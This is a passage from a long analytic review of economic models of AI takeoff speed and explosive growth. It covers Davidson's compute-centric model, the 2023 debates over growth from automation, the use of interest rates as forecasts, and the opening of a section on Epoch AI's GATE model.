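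To calculate how much partial automation adds, Davidson uses a standard formula for combining tasks that are imperfect substitutes. In simplified form, with a share x of tasks automated, output is

Y = [x·a^ρ + (1−x)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the amount of work AI puts into each automated task, and h is the amount people put into each remaining one. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how much a shortage of one kind of work limits the total. Davidson's best guess of −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, the value he had used in his exchange with Benjamin Jones.

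If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so h doubles. If AI only matches people on each task, output also doubles. If AI puts ten times as much work into each of its tasks as people put into each of theirs, output rises about 4.6-fold, and with unlimited AI it would rise eightfold. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64. The limit that Davidson gave Jones for automating half the economy was fourfold, lower than eightfold because it did not allow displaced workers to move to the remaining tasks.

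The same formula applies to research, with research done per year replacing output. In both cases, the full model reserves some tasks for physical equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. In software research, computing power for experiments takes the place of equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI without any new equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. Ten years of explosive growth would require output to rise nearly fourteenfold, so the economy would also have to build more machines or improve its technology.

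### The estimate and its range

Davidson reached three years in several stages. He began with a simple calculation that left out any help from AI. Developers would cross one of the four orders of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's chips, and the other three at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which takes eight years in all. The full model treated delays and bottlenecks more carefully, which lengthened this to about 12 years. Allowing AI to speed up research and economic growth then shortened it to five.

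He ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs, rejecting combinations that implied AI could already do far more than it did in 2023. This reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and was the main reason the median length of takeoff fell to about four years. The median fell further, to three years, because in some simulations AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

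In his estimates, Davidson added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, to allow for a sudden jump in progress. He also generally lengthened his estimates of takeoff by about 30% to allow for practical difficulties left out of the model.

| Percentile | Simulations (years) | Davidson's own estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
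| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The simulated figures exclude at least a tenth of the runs, those in which AI still couldn't do all cognitive tasks by 2100. In this model, takeoff tends to be slow when AGI is hard to build, so the excluded runs are probably among the slowest. Davidson chose the range for each input himself, so the simulations show how his uncertainties combine but can't correct for mistakes in the inputs.

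The amount of compute needed to train AGI is the input that most affects the length of takeoff. If AGI takes little compute to train, the gap can't be very wide, and developers will still be using a small share of the world's chips when they begin to cross it, so they can expand quickly. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 operations, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years. The next most influential inputs are, in order, the size of the gap, how much researchers duplicate each other's work, and the returns to software research. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work, and how much the remaining human tasks hold it back, have less effect.

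Davidson also reported what the simulated world looks like in the years before AI can do every cognitive task. These are median doubling times, in years:

| Time before full automation | World output | Software | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 21.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 5 years | 8.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A doubling time of 2.4 years means growth of about 33% a year, so the median simulated economy passes the 2021 report's threshold for explosive growth about two years before AI can do all cognitive work. Davidson warned that these growth rates are too high, because firms in the model start to use AI as soon as it is profitable. The table is therefore better evidence about the order of events than about growth in any given year. In the model, research on chips and algorithms speeds up sharply in the final few years, and output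 speeds up with it.

A slower takeoff does not necessarily delay full automation. For a fixed AGI requirement, a wider gap means that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks sooner, and this weaker AI then helps to develop AGI. Partly for this reason, the model gives a median date of 2043 for full automation, ten years earlier than Cotra's biological anchors, even though it uses her distribution for the compute required. Davidson argued that people who expect a very slow takeoff must give up one of three beliefs: that weaker AI will be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, that AGI will not take an extreme amount of compute, or that decades will separate the two. AI worth that much would attract enormous investment and speed up research, so developers would soon meet the requirement for AGI unless it was extreme.

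He expected the next stage to be even faster, with less than a year between AGI and AI that is far better than people at nearly everything, partly because AGI could improve its own software without waiting for new chips. Later models examine this idea in much more detail.

### What came from 2021 and what was new

Davidson presents the 2023 report mainly as an extension of Cotra's biological anchors. In the acknowledgements, he thanks the researcher Carl Shulman for introducing many of the core ideas, and Epoch for coding the model. He compares his treatment of automation to an early paper by Hanson. He also describes the report as putting numbers on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which argued that AGI would lead to accelerating growth but made no quantitative predictions. The 2021 report is less prominent. The full *Takeoff speeds report* links to it in a passage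 on how AI would speed up GDP growth, and elsewhere uses Roodman's figures for past doublings of world output.

The 2023 report relies on the 2021 report more than these references suggest. Both depend on the same growth feedback and theory of diminishing returns to research. The 2021 report's main finding is that growth models tend to predict much faster growth after full automation, and in 2023 Davidson treats this as settled enough to build on.

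The feedback loop in the 2023 model is narrower than the main one in the 2021 report, where AI could speed up progress in every technology. In the 2023 model, automation speeds up only research on chips and AI algorithms, while other technology improves at a fixed pace. This is close to the 2021 report's sketch of a loop that runs mainly through AI technology. The narrower loop makes the model depend less on the pessimistic estimate of research productivity for the American economy and more on estimates for two young, fast-changing fields. Those estimates were unstable. The data used in the 2021 sketch implied nearly seven doublings of software for each doubling of research, compared with 1.25 in 2023.

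The 2023 model's main additions are gradual automation and dates. In 2021 Davidson estimated the chance that a "virtual worker" would exist by 2080 and then asked what would follow. In the 2023 model, AI takes over tasks continuously, in proportion to the compute that went into it, so the simulation can give a date and growth rate for each level of automation. This partly answers Karnofsky's worry that he had never explained how AI would reach full automation. The model assumes that a sufficiently large training run would enable AI to do every cognitive task, and calculates when developers could afford one. It does not identify which tasks AI would take over or how.

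### Early responses

Soon after the report was published, Scott Alexander reviewed it in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He noted that people, himself included, had called this kind of scenario a slow takeoff, and he agreed with Davidson that the name was misleading. Progress can be gradual and still be very fast, he wrote, just as the side of Mount Everest is a continuous slope that nobody would want to ski down. This was the report's main disagreement with earlier writing on the subject, much of which had treated continuous progress as a reason to expect time to adapt.

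That earlier writing often measured takeoff by economic growth. Paul Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses the ratio between successive doubling times. Davidson's best guess was that output would go through a couple of doublings, each three or four times as fast as the one before. In Roodman's data, no doubling since 1913 was even twice as fast as the one before.

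Davidson listed what he considered the strongest arguments for a slower takeoff. One is that AI took decades to progress from weak human play to champion level in chess, Go and checkers, so it is odd to expect AI to cross the human range in most valuable work within ten years. He replied that investment in game-playing programs grew more slowly, that those programs did nothing to speed up AI research, and that ability varies much less among paid professionals than among all players. The last reply is the most useful, because AI would have to replace people who earn a living from a task. But all three are possible explanations that he had not tested, and he called the question very important for further study.

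Other objections concern what the model omits or simplifies. It has no separate input for data or for the practice environments where AI learns to do tasks, and high-quality data does not double every year or two as computing power does. It assumes that people move to new work as soon as AI takes over their old tasks. It also sets investment by rules that Davidson calls "hacky" instead of modelling companies' incentives to spend. Most of these simplifications make takeoff look faster than it would be, but the assumption of smooth progress may make it look slower. Davidson put about a 6% chance on a jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

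Trent Kannegieter, who studied the report and discussed it with Davidson, thought its dates were too early. With Davidson's encouragement, he published a review giving five arguments for later median dates. In this model, later dates usually go with a longer takeoff, although they would not by themselves lengthen it.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a public version of the model, lets readers test disagreements of this kind by entering their own values and seeing how the results change. In a later comment on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's post about the draft, one reader called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". The "unfortunately" is fair, because the two most influential inputs are guesses spread over many orders of magnitude, and the model is useful mainly for showing what follows from those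 guesses.

### The inputs compared with the evidence of 2026

Davidson's assumption about the speed of software progress has held up worst. He assumed that the algorithms used to train AGI were doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years. He called this conservative, since most measured doubling times in specific fields were one or two years. When he discussed what would happen after AGI, he used a doubling time of about a year.

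Later estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, doubling in less than five months. They placed models and tests of AI ability on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never been given the same test.

From 2020 to 2026, algorithmic efficiency would grow about 5-fold if it doubled every 2.5 years, and about 47,000-fold if it grew sixfold each year. These results differ by a factor of nearly 10^4, which is as large as the gap between Davidson's training requirements for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do 100%. On the slower assumption, a training run of 10^26 operations in 2026 would be worth about 5×10^26 with 2020 algorithms, far short of the 10^32 he thought AI would need to do 20% of cognitive work. On the faster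 assumption, it would be worth about 5×10^30, a factor of only 20 short.

Putting the faster rate into Davidson's simple calculation, with everything else unchanged, shortens takeoff from eight years to about three, even without help from AI. This may overstate the effect. If algorithms have improved much more than he thought, then AI progress since 2020 took more effective compute than he thought, and the rest of the way to AGI may take more as well, which would offset some of the speedup.

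In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Claude developer Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years (Kaplan 2026). He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their compute had usually been too high. A run of 10^26 operations would use about 33 times the compute of the largest run Davidson cited in 2023.

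IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said some models had used well below 10^26 operations, and that AI's growing role in algorithmic research might speed up progress even if training runs did not get much larger. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. But the claim covers only most models, and a commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Anthropic's largest models had used more than 10^26 operations.

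The disclosure supports the idea of effective compute, because better algorithms can evidently replace larger training runs. It fits the 2023 simulations less well. In Davidson's simple calculation, software supplies about a third of the growth in effective compute once developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, and spending and better hardware supply the rest. If algorithms supply most of the growth, the returns to software research matter more than his ranking of the inputs suggests, and limits on the size of training runs would slow takeoff less.

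Computing power could still be limiting progress in another way, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Kaplan still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds this into the research equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms, and E is the compute used for experiments, which replaces the number of researchers. The positive exponent β makes further improvements harder to find as algorithms get better. In this model, fast algorithmic progress comes partly from growing compute, so slower compute growth would eventually slow that progress too. Davidson's model includes experimental compute as one input among others, a reasonable compromise while nobody knows how easily clever researchers can make up for a shortage of it.

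It has also become less clear that one number can describe software. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considered algorithms whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. In a hypothetical example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Software and compute then cannot be treated as separate factors and multiplied, because part of the gain credited to the algorithm appears only when developers use more compute. Davidson argued that the distortion in AI companies' figures is small, because they probably measure their progress every few months and compute changes little in that time. That argument does not apply to comparisons over six years, such as the one with 2020 above, because compute grew a great deal over that period.

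Estimates also depend on whether they measure progress at the frontier or progress in matching existing models. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post from December 2025, suggested that the compute needed to match an existing model might fall as much as sixtyfold in a year. A commenter objected that the result came mainly from including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later developers could match such models with less compute without having improved on the best methods of the time. The sixfold estimate is safer to use for takeoff, which depends on progress at the frontier.

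Kaplan's article raises a further problem. It compares models by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data and the test conditions varied, so small differences between their results mean little.

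The 2023 model would count gains from reinforcement learning as better software, but it leaves out the supply of good practice tasks, on which those gains partly depend. Takeoff could be faster than Davidson estimated if developers can produce such tasks quickly, or slower if tasks run short, even while compute and algorithms keep improving. Davidson did anticipate a related development, arguing that letting AI think for longer could replace part of a larger training run and might reduce the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. Including this brought his best-guess date forward by about five years.

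Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends on four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The 2023 model predicts acceleration as AI takes over research, but a new training method could also cause it without AI doing any of the research.

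The same uncertainty affects the most direct evidence of feedback. The evaluation group METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had been up to October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up but disputes how much of it AI caused. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and counting the growth in computing power separately lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

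The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and may have done so because the company adopted the same training method later. If so, the speed-up would be a one-time gain rather than the start of a feedback loop. Telling the two apart would take a few more years of data on whether progress keeps accelerating.

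Some of the quantities that Davidson had to guess may soon be public. He assumed, for example, that about 20% of the world's computing power would eventually run AI that works on software. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they divide their computing power and how much of their research AI performs, and it gives figures for Anthropic itself. The proposal does not cover how much of the work in the wider economy AI could do, so it would not help to measure the gap between AI that could do 20% of that work and AI that could do all of it.

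## The 2023 debate over explosive growth from automation

Davidson's takeoff model assumed, as the 2021 report had concluded, that full automation would make the economy grow much faster. Other researchers were still debating this in 2023. Two researchers at Epoch AI reviewed the arguments on both sides and put the odds of such growth at about even. An economist at Open Philanthropy thought 10–20% was more realistic, and three other researchers pointed out that investors were behaving as if they didn't expect it.

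### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, asked what would happen to growth if AI could do nearly all human work. Open Philanthropy supported the project, and Davidson commented on it. Erdil and Besiroglu kept Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth but required only a single year in which GWP exceeds its previous peak by 30%, whereas Davidson required more than ten years of such growth.

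Their first argument is Davidson's condition for acceleration in different notation. Using the same estimate of research productivity, they also find that output must respond to accumulable inputs with an exponent above 0.68 for growth to accelerate.

The second argument needs no new ideas at all, only more workers. Suppose that a digital worker costs c dollars to build and that the economy saves a fraction s of its output. With technology fixed, they calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if

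c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Using Carlsmith's best guess for the computing power of the brain and 2023 chip prices, Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000. A saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a rich country, would then be enough. But the result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's higher estimate raises c to $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. If chip prices kept halving every two and a half years, they would make up that difference in about eight years. The calculation also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of around $100,000 for an industrial robot, and if every digital worker needed one, the necessary saving rate would be about 83%.

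Their third argument is that even a one-off jump in output could be large enough. If people keep a fraction f of all tasks and AI does unlimited amounts of the rest, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This is the formula from Davidson's takeoff model, rewritten for unlimited AI. With f at 10% and σ at 0.5, output rises a hundredfold, enough for about 17 years of 30% growth. With f at 25% and σ at one third, it rises eightfold, which lasts eight years. That would count as explosive for Erdil and Besiroglu but not for Davidson.

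If people who lost their jobs could not move to the remaining human tasks, the eightfold rise would be only twofold. The supply of AI would also be limited. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, though they considered this argument less robust than the other two.

### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu graded each objection on a verbal scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Their grades translate into these probabilities:

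| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital cannot expand fast enough | 10–33% |
| The harder tasks take too long to automate | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
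| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical limits | 1–10% |

They expected AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which countries have evaded, more than the rules that have held back nuclear power. AI would be worth far more than nuclear energy, and the cost of training it keeps falling, so enforcement would need increasing surveillance. They also cited Britain's attempts from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Britain eventually repealed them. This is good evidence that one country cannot keep a valuable technology from others, but weaker evidence about rules that keep AI out of a country's own hospitals and courts.

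They began their discussion of limits to investment with a historical case. After farming began, growth rose about thirtyfold before slow population growth stopped the acceleration. From that single case, they derived a 40% chance that some new constraint would appear before growth rose another tenfold. They then lowered this estimate because energy and land seemed plentiful. Sunlight delivers roughly a thousand times the energy people use, and towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Even if land use had to rise in proportion to output, output could grow about 67-fold, enough for 16 years of growth at 30%. For factories and equipment, they made the same comparison with China as Davidson, and added that China's growth had come near 15% in single years and that AI could help to double that rate. Delays of a few years between investment and its results made little difference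 in their model.

These estimates are more specific than anything in the 2021 report's reply to the objection about bottlenecks. But the land and energy figures only show how much exists, and the objection is mostly about how quickly people or machines could build the mines, power stations and transmission lines to use it.

Slow automation would prevent explosive growth by spreading the gains over time. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, it would grow only 12% a year. Physical work might cause such a delay if robots needed far more computing power and data than office software. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the longest plausible delay was 30 to 40 years, citing Cotra's work and Davidson's takeoff model. Their estimate therefore depends partly on Davidson's guess about the gap between early and full automation. They added that automating the last tasks would add the most value, because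 it would remove the last constraints on everything else. Steady automation could therefore produce slow growth for decades and then a sudden surge.

They were less worried about a preference for human workers, which they guessed would protect 5–10% of current tasks from automation. With an elasticity of 0.7, output could still rise a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. The same reasoning applies to unreliable AI, since a task that needs constant human supervision is in effect a human task. They took the objection about reliability more seriously because supervision might be needed for a quarter of all work.

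Their elasticities come from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy, with estimates from 0.45 to 0.87. Nobody knows whether the same range applies to tasks in an economy where AI does most of them.

Erdil and Besiroglu judged explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI can do most or all work, which on their scale means 33–66%. They called estimates below 20% unreasonably low. But if the nine objections were independent, giving each of the first five a 20% probability and each of the other four 5% would leave a 27% chance that none applied. Using the ends of their probability ranges instead gives 9% to 57%. They replied that the objections are correlated, because AI that was very good at solving problems would get around many obstacles at once, and because several objections depend on the same elasticity. This is reasonable, but they never estimated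 the correlation, and it has to account for much of the difference between 27% and 50%.

The review also presents Davidson's 30% as the probability of explosive growth once suitable AI exists, when it was his overall probability for the century. His probability given suitable AI was 60%, slightly higher than the review's, although readers could easily conclude the opposite. The review has no separate objection about the time that experiments take.

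### Clancy and Besiroglu in Asterisk

Besiroglu had argued the same case a few months earlier in the magazine Asterisk, against Matt Clancy, an innovation economist who was then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy. Their debate, *The Great Inflection?*, was about whether AI that could do most or all human tasks would raise economic growth per person to about 20% a year, ten times last century's rate, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10–20%.

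They agreed about the theory. In his newsletter post *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, Clancy wrote that fairly mainstream growth models imply the claim he was disputing. He had doubts about using those models so far outside the conditions economists built them to explain.

He described a version of the model by Aghion and his co-authors to show how automation can leave growth unchanged. Inventing new technology takes a huge number of tasks, none of which can be skipped. Each year machines start doing another 1% of them, which frees 1% of the workforce to help with the rest. But the remaining tasks also need 1% more work each year, because ideas get harder to find. The two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task.

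Besiroglu agreed that one of these was probably necessary, and expected both. He thought AI could multiply output by ten to a hundred even if people still did a quarter of all tasks, so a transition lasting a few decades would be fast enough. Citing Davidson's takeoff model, he argued that developers would have enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of the first 20%.

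They disagreed most about how fast AI would spread through the economy. Clancy pointed to the century of automation that had left growth unchanged, even though companies had ever stronger reasons to automate what was left. Besiroglu answered that each earlier machine did one narrow thing and required factories to reorganise around it. A general AI system could take over many jobs at once with less reorganisation, and companies can buy more computing power much faster than they can train more engineers. Clancy noted that, by Besiroglu's own figures, the computing power used to train AI had grown 100-million-fold in a decade without any effect on economic growth. (Besiroglu also said that it had doubled every six months, which would make it about a millionfold.)

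Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks". An AI might have to learn a trade at the speed of a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded what the work involves. Crops take time to grow, and people have only so many hours a day for films and games. Builders need planning permission and doctors need licences. Some intelligence would go into rival advertising campaigns or patent disputes, where each side's efforts cancel out the other's. He did not think any one bottleneck could prevent explosive growth, but he argued that each would slow a different part of the economy, while the parts without bottlenecks became cheap and made up little of GDP.

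Clancy added that research also has to wait for slow experiments. Besiroglu replied that with a thousand times as much research effort, researchers would run experiments in parallel. They could launch a hundred rocket designs at once, plan each test to yield more information, and replace some tests with simulations.

Running tests in parallel saves time, but it can require far more tests. Suppose an engineer has to find the one design in a thousand that works, and each test can rule out half of those that remain. Ten tests in a row are enough, but testing every design at once takes about a thousand. Replacing twenty tests in a row the same way would take about a million. A thousandfold increase in effort might therefore compress a short sequence of experiments into one round but shorten a long one much less. Simulation doesn't have this limit, but someone has to know the underlying science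 well enough to build the simulation, and Clancy was right to call these replies speculative.

Both made some concessions. Clancy accepted that advanced AI would very likely speed up growth, and that past accelerations were a reason to give explosive growth some chance. Besiroglu accepted that regulation might slow AI down considerably, and ended by recommending a probability between 25% and 75%. Their remaining disagreement was largely the one implicit in the review's arithmetic, over whether the obstacles to explosive growth are independent. Clancy's 10–20% is easy to defend if the obstacles are numerous and mostly independent, but too low if powerful AI would overcome most of them together.

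Erdil and Besiroglu later became more confident that explosive growth would come. They left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and in 2025 the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced them as convinced of explosive growth. But they did not expect full automation before about 2045, and they thought an intelligence explosion was implausible.

### A forecast from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for an answer in the bond market. They argued that investors who expected transformative AI would drive up long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) years in advance, whether they expected it to bring rapid growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and some reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer higher real rates to attract lenders. A high chance of extinction has the same effect, because nobody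 would be left to spend the savings.

Economists express the link with growth in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The rate ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including for the risk of dying, and is unrelated to the substitution parameter in Davidson's takeoff model, which is also written ρ. The parameter θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. At θ = 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

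With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. At Davidson's threshold of 30% growth, the rate is 31%. Someone who will consume 30% more next year values an extra dollar next year at about 77 cents today, so they will lend a dollar now only if they get back about $1.31.

This assumes that everyone is certain of the growth rate. Chow and his co-authors also calculated the real interest rate when nobody knows whether or when transformative AI will arrive. They used Cotra's probabilities, a growth rate of 30% if the AI is safe, and a 15% chance that it causes extinction. The resulting 30-year real rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Since the model gives too high a rate even without AI, they relied on the difference of about three percentage points.

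That difference is far smaller than the jump from 3% to 31% because a repayment is worth almost nothing to a lender who has died or become extremely rich. A bond's price therefore depends almost entirely on the other possible futures. Cotra's yearly probabilities imply about a 63% chance of transformative AI within 30 years. If repayment were worthless in all those cases, lenders would need about 3.3 percentage points of extra interest a year to compensate, which is close to the full model's result. Long-term rates can therefore indicate roughly how likely investors think an extreme future is, but they reveal very little about how fast investors expect growth to be.

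In the model, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raises the 30-year real interest rate by 0.5 percentage points, and a 20% chance raises it by 1.1. A 50% chance by 2032 raises it by 6.5 points, and a 50% chance by 2027 raises it by 13. No real rate in their data had ever passed 5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI within ten years, and that anyone who thought it more likely could make a great deal of money by betting that rates would rise. They developed the argument into an academic paper later that year, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

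They also found that high real rates had tended to precede fast growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. But they had only a few decades of data, with overlapping periods. Earlier studies that measured real rates differently had found a weak or even negative relationship.

### Replies to the interest-rate argument

One reply is that the growth might make only a small group rich, and everyone else would still want to save. Chow and his co-authors answered that wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices, and that 30% growth could hardly leave most people out.

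Inequality might even strengthen their conclusion. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect their wealth when transformative AI is invented to determine how much AI labour they will control. They accept a lower return on capital than on loans because wealth has this extra value, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition for AI labour.

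Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The Ramsey rule treats growth as more consumption of the same kind, which makes each extra dollar less useful. AI might instead create things that no one can buy today at any price. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing in 2040 has good reason to save for it, even if food and clothing will be almost free by then.

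A critic also challenged the extinction half of the argument, doubting that people who expected a catastrophe would borrow and spend, since it makes sense to plan for the futures in which one survives. Chow and his co-authors had little direct evidence on this and relied on studies of individual risk. For instance, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. That supports the idea that expecting a shorter life reduces investment in the future, but a person's own illness is very different from a disputed risk to everyone.

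### Real rates up to late 2026

Real rates have risen considerably since the end of 2022. The American 10-year real rate rose from 1.6% to 2.91% by 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year real rate had passed 3% by August, near its highest since 2008, while expected inflation stayed at about 2.4%, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026). Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase in 10-year yields between late February and September came from real rates.

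With the values used above, the Ramsey rule implies that a real interest rate of 2.91% corresponds to expected growth of 1.9% a year, which is ordinary. But the 30-year rate has risen by at least 1.4 percentage points since 2022. If AI were the only cause, that rise would correspond to a somewhat more than 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 in the model of Chow and his co-authors.

AI was clearly not the only cause of the rise in interest rates. It can also raise rates without anyone expecting explosive growth, because companies borrow to build data centres. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) connected the rise with heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, and the American government was heading for a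 deficit of about $1.9 trillion.

Others saw optimism in the bond market. In *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, Yasmin (2026) reported a JPMorgan Private Bank strategist's view that investors might be expecting an AI productivity boom. In *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, Klein (2026) thought traders were simply becoming confident that years of weak growth were over. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) instead blamed government debt, because long-term yields barely moved when investors sold AI shares in early November. This is weak evidence about expectations of growth over decades, because it covers a single week and the sale was set off by worries about data-centre permits and regulation.

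Two more systematic studies count against the simple version of the argument. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, made daily estimates of the long-run real interest rate that investors expected. This rate had risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but its movements in the three days around each major AI release added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch called the rest a puzzle.

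In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most after releases that led forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. Yields should have risen if faster AI progress meant faster growth for everyone.

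Both studies stop at the end of 2025, so they cannot explain the increase in 2026, but they show that investors respond to AI news in a way the Ramsey rule does not predict. Andrews and Farboodi suggest several reasons. Investors may have become less worried about an extreme outcome, or may expect AI to strengthen the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The gains may also go to wealthy households that save most of what they earn, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Yields could then fall even as investors became more confident of rapid growth. Low real rates are therefore good evidence against explosive growth only if bond buyers expect a share of it.

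## GATE, a 2025 model of compute, automation and growth

Low interest rates may mean that investors do not expect explosive growth. Conversely, a growth model can calculate how much people would invest in AI if they knew that it would eventually be able to do all human work. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI published such a model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. GATE covers much of the same ground as Davidson's 2023 model, but its investors look ahead, which changes the results a great deal.

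### Following a dollar through the model

GATE divides world output among consumption and four kinds of investment: ordinary capital (such as buildings and machines), computer chips, hardware research and software research. The last three belong to AI development, the first of the model's three parts.

At 2025 prices, a dollar spent on chips buys about 10^18 operations a year. Multiplying the world's total by the efficiency of its algorithms gives effective compute, as in the 2023 model. A dollar spent on software research makes the algorithms more efficient, according to

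g_S = θ·I^λ / S^b

Here S is software efficiency, g_S is its growth rate, I is annual spending on software research and θ sets the scale. The exponent b, which corresponds to 1−φ in Jones's equation, measures how much harder improvements become as algorithms get better. Hardware research follows the same rule, except that its improvements apply only to new chips, while software improvements also apply to chips already in use. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only about 10%. Progress also slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling, which for software is 10,000 times the 2025 level.

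The second part of the model turns effective compute into automation. Some of the compute goes into training, which determines the share of tasks that AI can do:

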